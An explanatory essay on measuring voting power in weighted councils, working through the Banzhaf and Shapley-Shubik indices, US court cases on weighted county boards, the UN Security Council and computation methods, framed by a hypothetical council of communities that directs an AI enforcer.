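# Voting power in weighted councils of communities, and who could command an AI enforcer

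## Councils of communities, weighted votes and the AI they direct

Voting power is a member's influence over the decisions of a voting body. Where each member has one vote and a majority decides, all members have equal power. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, as a company does with its shareholders and the International Monetary Fund does with its member countries. This makes a member's influence hard to judge from its share of the votes, since a member with 2% may have as much influence as one with 49%, and a member with 49% may have none.

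Attempts to measure voting power go back at least to 1787, when Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, made a rather crude one. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) dates the first properly scientific study to 1946, when Lionel Penrose proposed a measure based on probability. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. In 1965 the American jurist John Banzhaf, unaware of Penrose's paper, began to reinvent parts of it.

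Their tools work for any body with fixed votes and a fixed rule, including bodies that do not exist yet. An example is a council of self-governing communities that directs an AI system to enforce the rules between them. Ordinary councils rely on officials, soldiers and courts, who can hesitate. An AI enforcer might not, so it matters a good deal who can pass a decision and who can block one.

### A framework and someone to enforce it

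The idea of many communities under one set of ground rules comes from part III of the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick thinks no single society could suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and Moses. On this view, utopia is a framework in which people can found communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike, but may not force their vision of the good life on anyone else. The communities themselves need not be liberal. A kibbutz, for example, may require all its members to share equally, so that the only way to avoid sharing is to leave.

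The argument therefore depends heavily on people being able to leave. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that if members are coerced into staying, or would find it hard to move, a community's success in keeping them doesn't show that it suits them. Somebody has to make sure that members can leave freely and without much difficulty.

Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which would also stop communities from invading one another and settle conflicts they cannot resolve peacefully themselves. Some cases are difficult, such as a person who wants to leave after the community has paid for their education, a person who still has a punishment to serve, or a child who has never heard that other communities exist. Nozick then asks how to select this authority and make sure it does only what it is supposed to do, but declines to answer, having "nothing special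 to add" to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard offers a map of an unknown archipelago and a free ship to any group that wants to found a colony. He also sets up a united government, UniGov, with a military that every community helps to pay for. UniGov bans war between communities, stops them from harming each other through pollution, keeps out broadcasts that a community does not want, teaches every child about the other communities and flies out anyone who asks to leave. If a community stops someone from leaving, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

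Alexander describes this as a government that does very little, but that seems to understate its role. Someone has to decide how much carbon is too much, what counts as coercing a daughter to stay, and how strict the laws on child-rearing should be. Alexander's account gives the communities no procedure for making these decisions. A wizard starts the government, but Alexander doesn't address who would command it.

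Suppose an AI system does the enforcing, and a council with one seat for each community directs it. Suppose also that the AI carries out every valid decision the council makes and does nothing else. That is a large assumption about any real AI system, but it leaves the simpler question of who can produce a valid decision.

### Why the votes would be unequal

The simplest rule would give each community one vote, but a large community would probably refuse it because a village of 500 could cancel out a city of five million. Votes could instead be weighted by population. They could also be weighted by how much each community contributes to the cost of the enforcer, since those who pay most will want most of the say. Some communities can also refuse to join unless they get more votes, because they could defend themselves without the arrangement and the others know it.

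International organisations have weighted votes on several grounds. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review written partly with a joint AI project in mind, lists the World Bank (votes by share of capital), the fusion project ITER (by contribution), the satellite organisation Intelsat (by usage) and the Council of the European Union under the Treaty of Nice, where governments simply negotiated the numbers. The United States had a strong bargaining position over Intelsat because it could have built a satellite system alone, but it traded away some control for the good publicity of an international body. The International Seabed Authority, set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, has no weighted votes, and Forethought tentatively links this to the United States never having joined.

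Weighted voting exposes weaker members to exploitation and lowers compliance, according to Forethought's summary of the theory. An AI enforcer may raise compliance but make the exploitation worse. In an ordinary organisation, a small state that loses a vote can be slow to comply, which gives the large states some reason to bargain. If an enforcer compels compliance, the small community loses this leverage and has only the protection that the voting rule gives it.

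In *Reconciling Power and Equality*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) discuss a compromise called "voting by count and account". The council counts the same votes twice, first with every member equal and then with each weighted by its contribution or some other objective measure. A proposal passes only with a majority on both counts, so the important members and the general membership each have to agree.

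### Why each community votes as one block

A community with 40 votes has a strong reason to cast them all the same way instead of splitting them to match opinion among its residents. If 60% of residents favour a proposal, a proportional split gives 24 votes for and 16 against, a net 8 votes in favour. Casting every vote for the majority's side gives a net 40.

*The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) proves that this reasoning holds quite generally. In its model, each group chooses a rule for turning its members' opinions into votes, and wants the best expected result for those members. Casting all the votes for the majority's choice is the best strategy whatever the other groups do. Yet if every group has less than half of the total weight, they would all do better under some other set of rules, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is partly because block voting discards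 information about how divided each community is, since a community that splits 51 to 49 casts all its votes for one side, just as a unanimous one does.

No community gains by giving up block voting on its own. Most American states have cast their presidential electoral votes as a block since the 1830s, and when Colorado's voters considered a proportional split in 2004, only 34.1% supported it. In the model, the heavier side wins, so it does not strictly cover councils that require more than a simple majority, but the incentive looks much the same there. Some organisations also require block voting. Forethought notes, for example, that World Bank directors may not split the votes they hold.

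### Winning, blocking and having no say

The theory of voting power deliberately uses a simple model of voting. Each council member votes yes or no on a proposal, and either the proposal passes or the status quo stays. Felsenthal and Machover leave out abstention, as nearly all of the literature does. A council of *n* members therefore has 2ⁿ possible patterns of votes, so two members have 4, three have 8 and five have 32.

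A member's weight is the number of votes it casts, always as a block. The threshold, which many authors call the quota, is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass. A winning coalition is any set of members whose weights add up to at least the threshold. Felsenthal and Machover avoid the word "coalition" because it suggests an alliance, but in this theory it means only a set of members, whether or not they are allied.

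The smallest cases show most of what can happen. *De Facto Control* (2017), a paper on the law of corporate nationality, gives the example of two shareholders with 51 and 49 votes. If the threshold is 51, the larger shareholder is a dictator, a member whose vote settles every result. The other is a null member, whose votes can never change a result, and would be no worse off with 10 votes or none. If the threshold rises to 67, neither can pass anything without the other. Each then has a veto, the ability to stop any decision alone, so they have equal influence although their weights have not changed.

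A member can have a veto without being a dictator. If three members have 50, 30 and 20 votes and the threshold is 51, the member with 50 can't pass a decision alone but can with either of the others. Both of these two-member coalitions are minimal, which means that neither would win without both its members. All three members together also win, but that coalition is not minimal, since it can spare the member with 30 or the member with 20. The member with 50 has a veto, and the other two can also stop a decision if they act together, because in either case the remaining 50 votes are one short. A set of members that can stop a decision by withholding its votes is called a blocking coalition. A coalition is blocking if the total minus its votes is below the threshold.

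Usage of "blocking" varies a little, and *The topology of simple games* (2025) reserves it for coalitions that can stop a decision but cannot pass one. The paper also gives an example of four members in two pairs, where a proposal needs at least one yes from each pair, so two coalitions with no member in common can both win. This would be alarming in a council that commands an enforcer, because the two coalitions could issue valid orders that contradict each other. A weighted council prevents this by setting the threshold above half of all the votes.

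A council can have null members even if it has no dictator. With votes of 50, 49 and 1 and a threshold of 60, the two large members must agree to pass anything, and once they do, the third member's vote makes no difference. *Voting Games*, a column of the American Mathematical Society, gives a less contrived example. Five cities with 70,000, 40,000, 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 people sit on a county council with one vote per 10,000 people, so they have 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 votes, and the threshold is 10. The smallest city could matter only if some of the others reached exactly 9 votes without it, and no combination of 7, 4, 3 and 3 adds up to 9. Its people have a representative but no influence, even though its votes are proportional to its population. Luxembourg's people were in the same position for a time in the early European Community.

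The full list of minimal winning coalitions is enough to identify members with a veto, null members and dictators. Under the definitions in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), a member with a veto belongs to every minimal winning coalition, and a null member belongs to none. If there is a dictator, the only minimal winning coalition consists of the dictator alone.

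### Votes of 49, 49 and 2

In a council of three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes and a threshold of 51, no member can win alone. The two large members together have 98 votes, and either of them with the small one has exactly 51. Any two members can therefore win together, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as each member with 49.

If each member instead has a single vote and the threshold is 2, the same coalitions win, so the council is the same as far as decisions go. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) states that every weighted council can be described by more than one set of weights. The weights matter only because they determine which coalitions win.

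The same thing can happen without such a neat tie. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) describes a council whose four members have 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, with a threshold of 51. Any two of the first three can win, and the member with 2 votes has no power. So 2 votes can carry as much power as 49 in one council and none in another. Course notes from HKUST, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, give a real example from Canada's parliament, where Pierre Trudeau's Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. Any two of the three leading parties made a majority, and the other 17 seats could never change the result. The New Democrats had well under a third of the Liberals' seats but the same power under the voting rules. The seat numbers don't show whether the Liberals and Tories would ever have wanted to vote together.

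### The council of five

A slightly larger council gives these ideas more room. Let community A have 40 votes, B 25, C 20, D 10 and E 5, which makes 100. If a decision needs 51, there are four minimal winning coalitions:

- A and B, with 65 votes
- A and C, with 60
- A, D and E, with 55
- B, C and D, with 55

A is by far the largest community but has no veto, since B, C and D can pass a decision without it. No community is null, though E comes close because it appears on the list only with A and D, whose 50 votes are one short of passing a decision. C's 20 votes give it the same power as B's 25, since swapping B and C throughout the list leaves it unchanged.

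This council takes two kinds of decision, instructions and amendments. An instruction directs the enforcer under the existing rules. For example, if D's militia crosses into C, the council might instruct the enforcer to drive it back. An amendment changes the rules, such as how much notice a community may demand from a resident who wants to leave, or how much smoke may drift over a border before it counts as harm.

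Organisations tend to make amendments harder to pass than ordinary decisions. According to Forethought, the World Bank's original lending arm takes ordinary decisions by a majority of votes but requires 85% for an amendment. The higher threshold makes sense because an amendment governs every later case, not just the one at hand, and could even rewrite the weights and thresholds themselves. Nozick would allow changes to the details of the framework but not to its voluntary nature. Without some such limit, a large enough coalition could vote away the right to leave.

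An instruction to the enforcer can have the same effect as an amendment to the rules. Suppose that A wants to blockade E, that the rules forbid aggression, and that A has enough allies to pass an instruction but not an amendment. The allies could instruct the enforcer not to treat a blockade as aggression, leaving the text of the rules unchanged. At the World Trade Organization, an interpretation of members' obligations needs approval from three-quarters of the members, the same share that Forethought gives for WTO amendments. A council of communities would need a similar requirement for interpretations, or its amendment threshold would protect very little.

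## The Banzhaf index: counting the coalitions a member can swing

The list of minimal winning coalitions shows which communities have a veto and which are null, but not how much more influence A has than D. The Banzhaf index measures this. To calculate it, we go through every way the other members could vote and count the cases, called swings, in which a given member's vote would change the result.

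### Swings in the council of five

E has 5 of the 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. The other four communities can each vote yes or no, which makes 2⁴ = 16 patterns (2ⁿ⁻¹ in a council of *n* members). E has a swing when the yes votes fall short of 51 without E and reach it with E, so the others must supply between 46 and 50. This happens in only one of the 16 patterns, when A and D vote yes and B and C vote no.

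A has a swing whenever the others supply between 11 and 50 votes. They supply too few if none of them votes yes, or if only D or only E does. They don't need A if B, C and D all vote yes, with or without E. That rules out five of the 16 patterns and leaves A with 11 swings. The same count for every community gives 25 swings in all.

| Community | Votes | Yes votes from the others that give it a swing | Swings | Absolute value | Banzhaf index |
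|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 11 to 50 | 11 | 11/16 | 44% |
| B | 25 | 26 to 50 | 5 | 5/16 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 31 to 50 | 5 | 5/16 | 20% |
| D | 10 | 41 to 50 | 3 | 3/16 | 12% |
| E | 5 | 46 to 50 | 1 | 1/16 | 4% |

As before, B has no more power than C despite its five extra votes. Those votes could put B ahead only where 25 votes are enough to pass a decision and 20 are not, which requires between 26 and 30 yes votes from A, D and E. Those three can together cast 15 votes or fewer, or 40 or more, but nothing in between. B's extra votes do increase its power, but they increase C's equally. If B had only 20 votes, B, C and D together would have 50, one short of the threshold, and B and C would each drop to 4 swings.

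### A probability and a share

The last two columns of the table express the same swings in different ways. If *s*ᵢ is the number of swings that member *i* has, then:

- the absolute Banzhaf value of *i* is *s*ᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹
- the Banzhaf index of *i* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

The absolute value is the probability that member *i*'s vote will change the result if every other member tosses a fair coin to decide how to vote. (Some authors divide by 2ⁿ, which halves it.) It also determines how often a member is on the winning side. A null member is there half the time, by luck. Any other member's chance is one half plus half its absolute value, which comes to 53% for E and 84% for A.

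A member's index is its share of all the swings in the council, so the members' indices always add up to 100%. This makes the index suitable for comparing members under one rule, but misleading for comparing one rule with another. Suppose the council switches to unanimity. Each community then has a single swing, when the other four all vote yes, so every index is 20%. B's index was already 20%, so it doesn't change, although B's chance of deciding a vote falls from 5 in 16 to 1 in 16. E's index rises from 4% to 20%, but its chance of deciding a vote is still 1 in 16.

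Felsenthal and Machover (2004) report in *Voting Power Measurement* that scholars commonly made the mistake of comparing two rules by looking at which gave a member the higher index, and that they once misread the index themselves. To find out whether a change of threshold, membership or weights helps a community, one needs the absolute Banzhaf value.

### Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman

Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly on genetics and psychiatry, published a paper on voting in 1946. It seems to have been prompted by the founding of the United Nations and the hope, common at the time, that it would grow into a world government. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and from this he derived a square-root rule for how many votes nations of different sizes should have. Hardly anyone took the work up. Felsenthal and Machover suggest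 this was partly because the Cold War ended the hope of world government.

John Banzhaf came to the subject through American election law. In 1962 and 1964, the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, as far as possible. A legislature with unequal districts could try to comply by giving the representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf's 1965 article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", argued against this and proposed measuring a legislator's power by the number of situations in which they can determine the outcome.

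Banzhaf said at first that he was making no assumption about how likely each situation was. But without such an assumption, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, there is no reason to count all situations equally. By 1968 Banzhaf was describing all combinations as equally likely beforehand and measuring power as a fraction of them, which is Penrose's measure. His followers later introduced the index that adds up to 100%.

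Other researchers later developed similar measures. In a 1969 paper, Douglas Rae examined how often a voter would agree with the result, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's or Penrose's work. The sociologist James Coleman, who also seems not to have known Banzhaf's work, published his own measures in 1971, separating a member's power to start action from its power to prevent it.

Weighted voting can work better than Banzhaf's title suggests. Felsenthal and Machover tested Luther Martin's 1787 fear that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives. They treated the 13 states as blocks of between 1 and 10 votes, with a threshold of 33, and found power almost exactly proportional to votes, so Martin's fear was largely unfounded. When 13 members vary gradually in size, there are many ways to reach most totals, so an extra vote usually lets a member swing more coalitions. Power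 is more likely to be out of proportion to votes in councils with a few large members and a few tiny ones.

### Nassau County

Banzhaf's best-known example was one of these, the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island in New York. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors, and four other communities had one each. In the version usually taught, Hempstead's supervisors had 9 votes each, North Hempstead's had 7, Oyster Bay's had 3, and Glen Cove's and Long Beach's had 1 each. A decision needed 16 of the 30 votes.

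Any two of the three largest members could pass a decision, since 9 + 9 makes 18 and 9 + 7 makes exactly 16. One of them could not do so even with all three small members, because together they had only 9 + 5 = 14 votes at most. So a decision passed exactly when at least two of the large members supported it, and Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach were null. Each large member had 16 swings, one for each way the other five members could vote with the other two large members disagreeing, and the small members had none. A later set of weights that also appears in teaching materials gives Hempstead's supervisors 31 votes each, Oyster Bay 28, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each, with a threshold of 58. Any two of the three largest members can again pass a decision, and the other three are null, but Oyster Bay is now one of the three largest and North Hempstead has no power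 despite its 21 votes.

Both versions appear to break a rule in the county charter that no town may cast more than half of the board's votes, since Hempstead has 60% in the first and 54% in the second. The Second Circuit's *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), a federal appeals ruling that reviews the board's history, quotes the rule. The first version may be explained by how the rule was applied. Hempstead's population may have entitled it to 24 of 36 votes, which the charter cut to 18, with the six lost votes still counted in the total, so a majority was still 19.

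If the threshold was 19, no member was null. Hempstead's two supervisors together had 18 votes and needed one more, which either of the smallest communities could supply. Each Hempstead supervisor had 15 swings, North Hempstead and Oyster Bay had 9 each, and Glen Cove and Long Beach had 1 each, or 2% of the total. In that case the smallest two had little power, but they did not face the complete exclusion that made the example famous.

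### From Iannucci to Morris

The courts took Banzhaf seriously for a while. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered plans in two other counties, Washington and Saratoga, to base each town's votes on its population. Washington County's towns ranged from 426 people to 11,012. The court held that a representative's power to affect legislation by voting should roughly match the constituency's share of the population. A plan would fail, for example, if a legislator with 60% of the people also had 60% of the votes, and therefore all the power under majority rule, or if a legislator representing 5% of the people had no power because they could never cast a deciding vote.

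The court distinguished this power from influence. It saw nothing unconstitutional in some legislators swaying their colleagues through expertise, wealth or a reputation for honesty. It considered only the theoretical power that the voting rule gives, so how a board had behaved in practice would not be relevant evidence. Since nobody could tell by looking whether the two plans passed the test, any county that wanted weighted voting would have to produce a computer analysis. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that the challengers should have to prove a plan unfair. He thought the alternatives were no better, since equal districts meant either an unwieldy board or merging small towns into districts with large ones.

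Three years later the same court struck down Nassau's weights in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970). This time the weights disadvantaged the largest community, Hempstead, which had 57% of the county's people but only 49.6% of the votes. The charter would have kept it below a majority however much it grew. The county then began to set its weights by computed voting power.

The weights it adopted in 1982 show how well this can work. Hempstead's two supervisors had 30 and 28 votes, Oyster Bay had 22, North Hempstead 15, Long Beach 7 and Glen Cove 6, and a decision needed 65 of the 108. There are 52 swings, of which Hempstead's supervisors have 28, Oyster Bay 11, North Hempstead 9, Long Beach 3 and Glen Cove 1. Hempstead has 54% of the swings and 56% of the population, and every community's share of the swings is within about three percentage points of its share of the population. But Long Beach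 has three times the power of Glen Cove for one extra vote. These figures also assume that Hempstead's two supervisors vote independently. If they vote together, nothing can pass without them and Glen Cove has no swings.

A small council can't always match power closely to population, because it has few possible distributions of power. With three members and a threshold above half, the index can only be 100–0–0, 50–50–0, 60–20–20 or a third each, whatever the weights. Three communities with 45%, 35% and 20% of the people therefore can't have power in proportion to their populations.

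The US Supreme Court was less receptive to the idea. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), it called Banzhaf's approach theoretical and said it left out party, race and past voting. It returned to the subject in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). New York City's Board of Estimate had three citywide members with two votes each and five borough presidents with one each, so Brooklyn's 2.2 million people had one borough vote, the same as Staten Island's 350,000.

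The city relied on the Banzhaf index because it made this inequality look smaller. Its calculation gave each citywide member 104 of 552 swings, or 18.8%, and each borough president 48, or 8.7%. (These counts are twice those given by the method above, because the city counted each swing once with the member voting yes and once with the member voting no. The shares are the same.) The city then combined these shares with a resident's chance of deciding the election of each representative, and found that voting power differed between boroughs by at most 30.8%. Comparing population per representative, with the citywide members included, gave a maximum difference of 78%.

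The Court declined to rely on the index. It repeated its objections from 1971 and agreed with the appeals court that the calculation did not reflect how the board worked in practice. It also reasoned that the right to vote has value in itself. Citizens who elect one representative are worse off than those in a district half the size that also elects one, and showing this does not require calculating how much power each representative has over decisions. The Court held that the board's structure was unconstitutional. Justice Blackmun added that even the city's own figure of 30.8% would have been too high.

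Part of the Court's reasoning seems weak, because counting people per representative also ignores party, race and voting habits. The Court admitted that its approach doesn't examine whether districts have equal power over legislation. Penrose had already defended the assumption of random voting in 1952, when he wrote that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict and so closer to random than voters suppose. The index is also meant to be theoretical. It measures the power that the rules give each member, which is what the drafters of a constitution control. A council of communities that doesn't exist yet has no voting habits to examine.

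But the Court was right that the index can't show how a working board behaves, which a citizen with a complaint about one may reasonably want to know. It was also reasonable to prefer a test that voters could understand.

Nassau's board lasted only a few years after Morris. According to Nassau County's *History*, a federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in April 1993, and a county legislature replaced it. The complaint in that case, *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), described the board's weighted voting as a method "devised by Prof. John F. Banzhaf III", although Banzhaf had written "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". The Iannucci standard survives elsewhere in the state. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 New York counties that still use weighted voting.

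### Fair coins at high thresholds

One of these, Ontario County, asked a member of de Raaij's team to calculate its weights. The town of Victor has 14.1% of the population, and the next largest has 12.6%. For decisions that need three-quarters of the votes, giving Victor about 14% of the power meant giving it 26.5% of the votes. Because that is more than a quarter, Victor could block any such decision alone, even though every town's power, as measured by the index, closely matched its population.

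The example of unanimity in the council of five helps to explain this. As the threshold rises, large and small members alike become necessary and their swing counts move closer together, so a large member needs more and more votes to keep its share of the swings. The index at a high threshold also depends on situations that hardly ever arise in its own model. If 21 towns toss fair coins, the yes votes usually come to about half the total and rarely come near three-quarters.

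De Raaij and colleagues propose that each member should vote yes with a probability equal to the threshold, so 75% when a decision needs three-quarters of the votes. Close results are then common again, and in large councils of small members, power is roughly proportional to votes. They compared the two methods for the largest town in each of the 16 counties. Fair coins gave the largest town in seven counties a veto that its population did not warrant. The new method gave each of these largest towns slightly less than its proportional share, and in Hamilton County it denied the town a veto that its population only just warranted. They also prove that the new method does not fully solve the problem, because one can construct councils in which a member with a tiny share still gets a veto.

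The new method assumes that members become more willing to agree as the threshold rises. This may well be realistic, because sponsors tend to hold back proposals that have no chance. But the main attraction of the fair coin was that it avoided assumptions about behaviour.

Accounting for alliances involves a similar trade-off. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) weights each coalition by how plausible it is, so a party that nobody will cooperate with has less power than the ordinary count would give it. This should describe a real parliament better, but someone has to supply the weights, and communities negotiating a charter would probably argue over them.

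### Counting in larger councils

Listing every pattern is easy for five members but soon becomes impractical as members are added. Ontario County's 21 towns have about a million patterns for each member, which a computer can list quickly. With 50 members, there are over 500 trillion for each.

Fortunately, one doesn't need to know which coalitions exist, only how many there are with each total. The votes in the council of five are all multiples of 5, so it is simpler to count in fives. A then has 8 units, B 5, C 4, D 2 and E 1, and a decision needs 11. D has a swing when the others supply 9 or 10. To count these cases, start with the empty coalition, whose total is 0, and bring in the other members one at a time. Each new member doubles the list by adding its own votes to every total already there:

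- with E, the totals are 0 and 1
- with C, they are 0, 1, 4 and 5
- with B, they are 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9 and 10
- with A, the list gains 8, 9, 12, 13, 13, 14, 17 and 18

The finished list contains 9 twice and 10 once, so D has 3 swings, as before. This method saves no work with only 16 coalitions, but a computer can store repeated totals as a count (two coalitions with 9, one with 10), so the list is never longer than the number of possible totals. Fifty members with up to 100 votes each can produce at most 5,001 different totals. Programmers call this dynamic programming. Mathematicians write the same calculation as a generating function, here (1 + *x*)(1 + *x*⁴)(1 + *x*⁵)(1 + *x*⁸). Exponents add when the brackets are multiplied out, just as votes add when members join, so the number in front of *x*⁹ is the number of coalitions with 9 units.

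The method is fast only while the numbers of votes are fairly small. If weights have dozens of digits, almost every coalition may have a different total, and the list of totals becomes about as long as the list of coalitions it was meant to replace. A member with a single vote has a swing only if some of the others' votes add up to exactly one less than the threshold. Finding out whether some numbers in a set add up to a given target is a well-known hard problem in computer science, and counting all the ways to do it is harder still. Calculating the Banzhaf index exactly is one of a class of counting problems, called #P-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one. Real councils rarely come near this limit. Even with exact populations as weights, a list of several million totals is manageable.

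The simple procedure builds a new list for each member, leaving that member out. A method from November 2025, which is faster for large councils, builds one list for the whole council and derives each member's list from it by removing that member (Kakimura and Terai, 2025, *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*). In the council of five, the numbers of coalitions with totals of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The number that total 9 without D is the number that total 9 minus the number of those that contain D. Because D has 2 units, the number that contain D equals the number that total 7 without D. Repeating the subtraction for 7, 5, 3 and 1 gives 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

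In algebra, this amounts to dividing the generating function by 1 + *x*². The result is an infinite series, the "formal power series" of the title, but only the terms below the threshold matter. The method also keeps running totals, so a member's swings are the difference between two entries. Removing a member with *w* votes takes about *q*/*w* steps, where *q* is the threshold, and members with equal votes share one calculation. The total work grows roughly as *n* + *q* log *q*, whereas the best earlier methods took about *n* × *q* steps. For a thousand members and a threshold of a million, that is tens of millions of steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors and treating arithmetic on very large numbers as a single step.

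If even this is too slow, a computer can estimate how often a member has a swing by tossing a coin for each of the other members, checking for a swing, and repeating this many times. With 10,000 rounds, the estimate for B would usually fall within a percentage point of the true 31%. Sampling is less useful for the smallest members. A community with a swing in one of every million patterns would probably show none in 10,000 rounds, and would then look the same as a null community.

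## The Shapley-Shubik index, and when to prefer it

The Banzhaf index is based on a model of voting in which all members decide at once. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik instead modelled members as joining in support of a proposal one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. Napel notes in *Voting Power* (2017) that coalitions often form one member at a time, with the keenest members presumably joining first.

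The two indices hardly differ in the council of five. But in the UN Security Council, a permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one by the Banzhaf index, and more than a hundred times by the Shapley-Shubik index.

### Counting orders in the council of five

If the communities join in the order C, E, A, D, B, the total goes from 20 to 25 to 65, so A is pivotal. Five communities can join in 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Exactly one community is pivotal in each order, so the indices add up to 100% without rescaling.

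The swings from the Banzhaf count can be used to calculate the index without writing out all 120 orders, because a community is pivotal when the members that joined before it form a coalition it can swing. The only new step is to count the orders that correspond to each swing. E's single swing occurs when only A and D are already in favour, so E is pivotal when A and D come before it and B and C come after. Each pair can be arranged in two ways, which makes four orders.

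In general, if *s* members have joined before member *i*, they can have done so in *s*! orders, and the remaining *n* − *s* − 1 members can follow in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. Dividing by the number of all orders gives the weight of the swing:

*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

The index of *i* is the sum of these weights over all the coalitions it can swing, with 0! equal to 1. In a council of five, a swing corresponds to 6 orders if one or three others have already joined, and to 4 if two have. It would correspond to 24 if nobody or everybody else had joined, but that never happens here, because no community has 51 votes alone and any four have at least 60.

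| Community | Swings after one other | Swings after two others | Swings after three others | Pivotal orders | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 54 | 45% | 44% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 11.7% | 12% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.3% | 4% |

Unlike the Banzhaf index, the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to swings in very small and very large coalitions. E scores slightly lower on it because E's only swing is in a middle-sized coalition. According to Napel, the two indices never rank members differently in a weighted council. They can do so only under rules that no set of weights can describe, such as some that require two separate committees to agree.

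### The Security Council

Shapley and Shubik (1954), writing with constitutional reform in mind in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, warned that a voting system may contain a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. They wanted a way to find it in advance. Their examples included the US Congress and the UN Security Council, which then had 11 members. A Security Council resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, which together had 98.7% of the power by their index.

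The Council now has 15 members and needs nine votes. If the five permanent members are all among the first eight to join, the ninth is an elected member and is pivotal. Otherwise the last permanent member to join is pivotal, since at least nine members are in favour once it has joined. There are 3,003 ways to place the five permanent members in a line of 15, and 56 of these put all five in the first eight places. The ten elected members therefore share 56/3,003, or 1.9%, and the permanent members share the other 98.1%. Each permanent member has 19.6% and each elected member has 0.19%.

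For the Banzhaf index, a permanent member has a swing when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which happens in 848 patterns. An elected member has a swing when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which happens in 84 patterns. The permanent members together have 5 × 848 = 4,240 swings and the elected members have 10 × 84 = 840, so the permanent members hold 83.5% of all swings.

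Most of the gap comes from very large coalitions. On average, the last permanent member to join is about 13th in line, and by then the proposal usually has more elected supporters than it needs. The coalition of all 14 other members gives a permanent member only one of its 848 swings. But each permanent member joins last in one of every 15 orders and is always pivotal when it does, so this swing accounts for about a third of its Shapley-Shubik index.

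The indices also differ on whether an elected seat lost power in the enlargement of 1965, which added four elected members. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, a popular article, points out that a single elected member lost power by the Shapley-Shubik index, although the elected members as a group gained. A permanent member had 91 times the power of an elected one before the enlargement and 105 times after it. By the Banzhaf index, an elected member's share rose slightly, from 1.59% to 1.65%, and so did its chance of deciding a vote.

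These figures don't quite describe the real Council, because they treat an abstention by a permanent member as a veto. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against, so nine elected members could pass one while all five permanent members abstained. The figures therefore probably understate the elected members' power. Felsenthal and Machover found that the literature on voting power had almost always misstated this rule.

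### Fair coins or a shared probability

In 1977 Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley-Shubik index, like the absolute Banzhaf value, can be read as the probability that a member's vote changes the result. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that the other members all vote yes with the same unknown probability *p*, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, whereas the Banzhaf value assumes that they each toss a fair coin. One can think of *p* as the general appeal of a proposal.

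E again makes a simple example. With fair coins, its one swing has a chance of 1/16. With a shared probability, the chance that A and D vote yes and B and C vote no is *p*²(1 − *p*)², which averages 1/30 over all values of *p*, and this is E's index of 3.3%. The general calculation gives exactly the weight that came from counting orders:

∫₀¹ *p*ˢ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ d*p* = *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

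To see why the two methods agree, suppose each community has its own random level of reluctance and votes yes if a proposal's appeal exceeds it. As the appeal rises from 0 to 1, the communities switch to yes, least reluctant first, and every order is equally likely.

A shared probability makes members agree more often. Two communities vote the same way half the time with fair coins, but two-thirds of the time with a shared *p*. All five communities agree in one in 16 votes with coins, and in one in three with a shared *p*. This also explains the Security Council result. If all five permanent members vote yes, *p* is probably high, and each elected member then votes yes with a probability of 6/7. The proposal is likely to get far more than the four elected votes it needs, so any one elected member's vote is unlikely to matter. With fair coins, the permanent members' votes carry no information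 about anyone else's.

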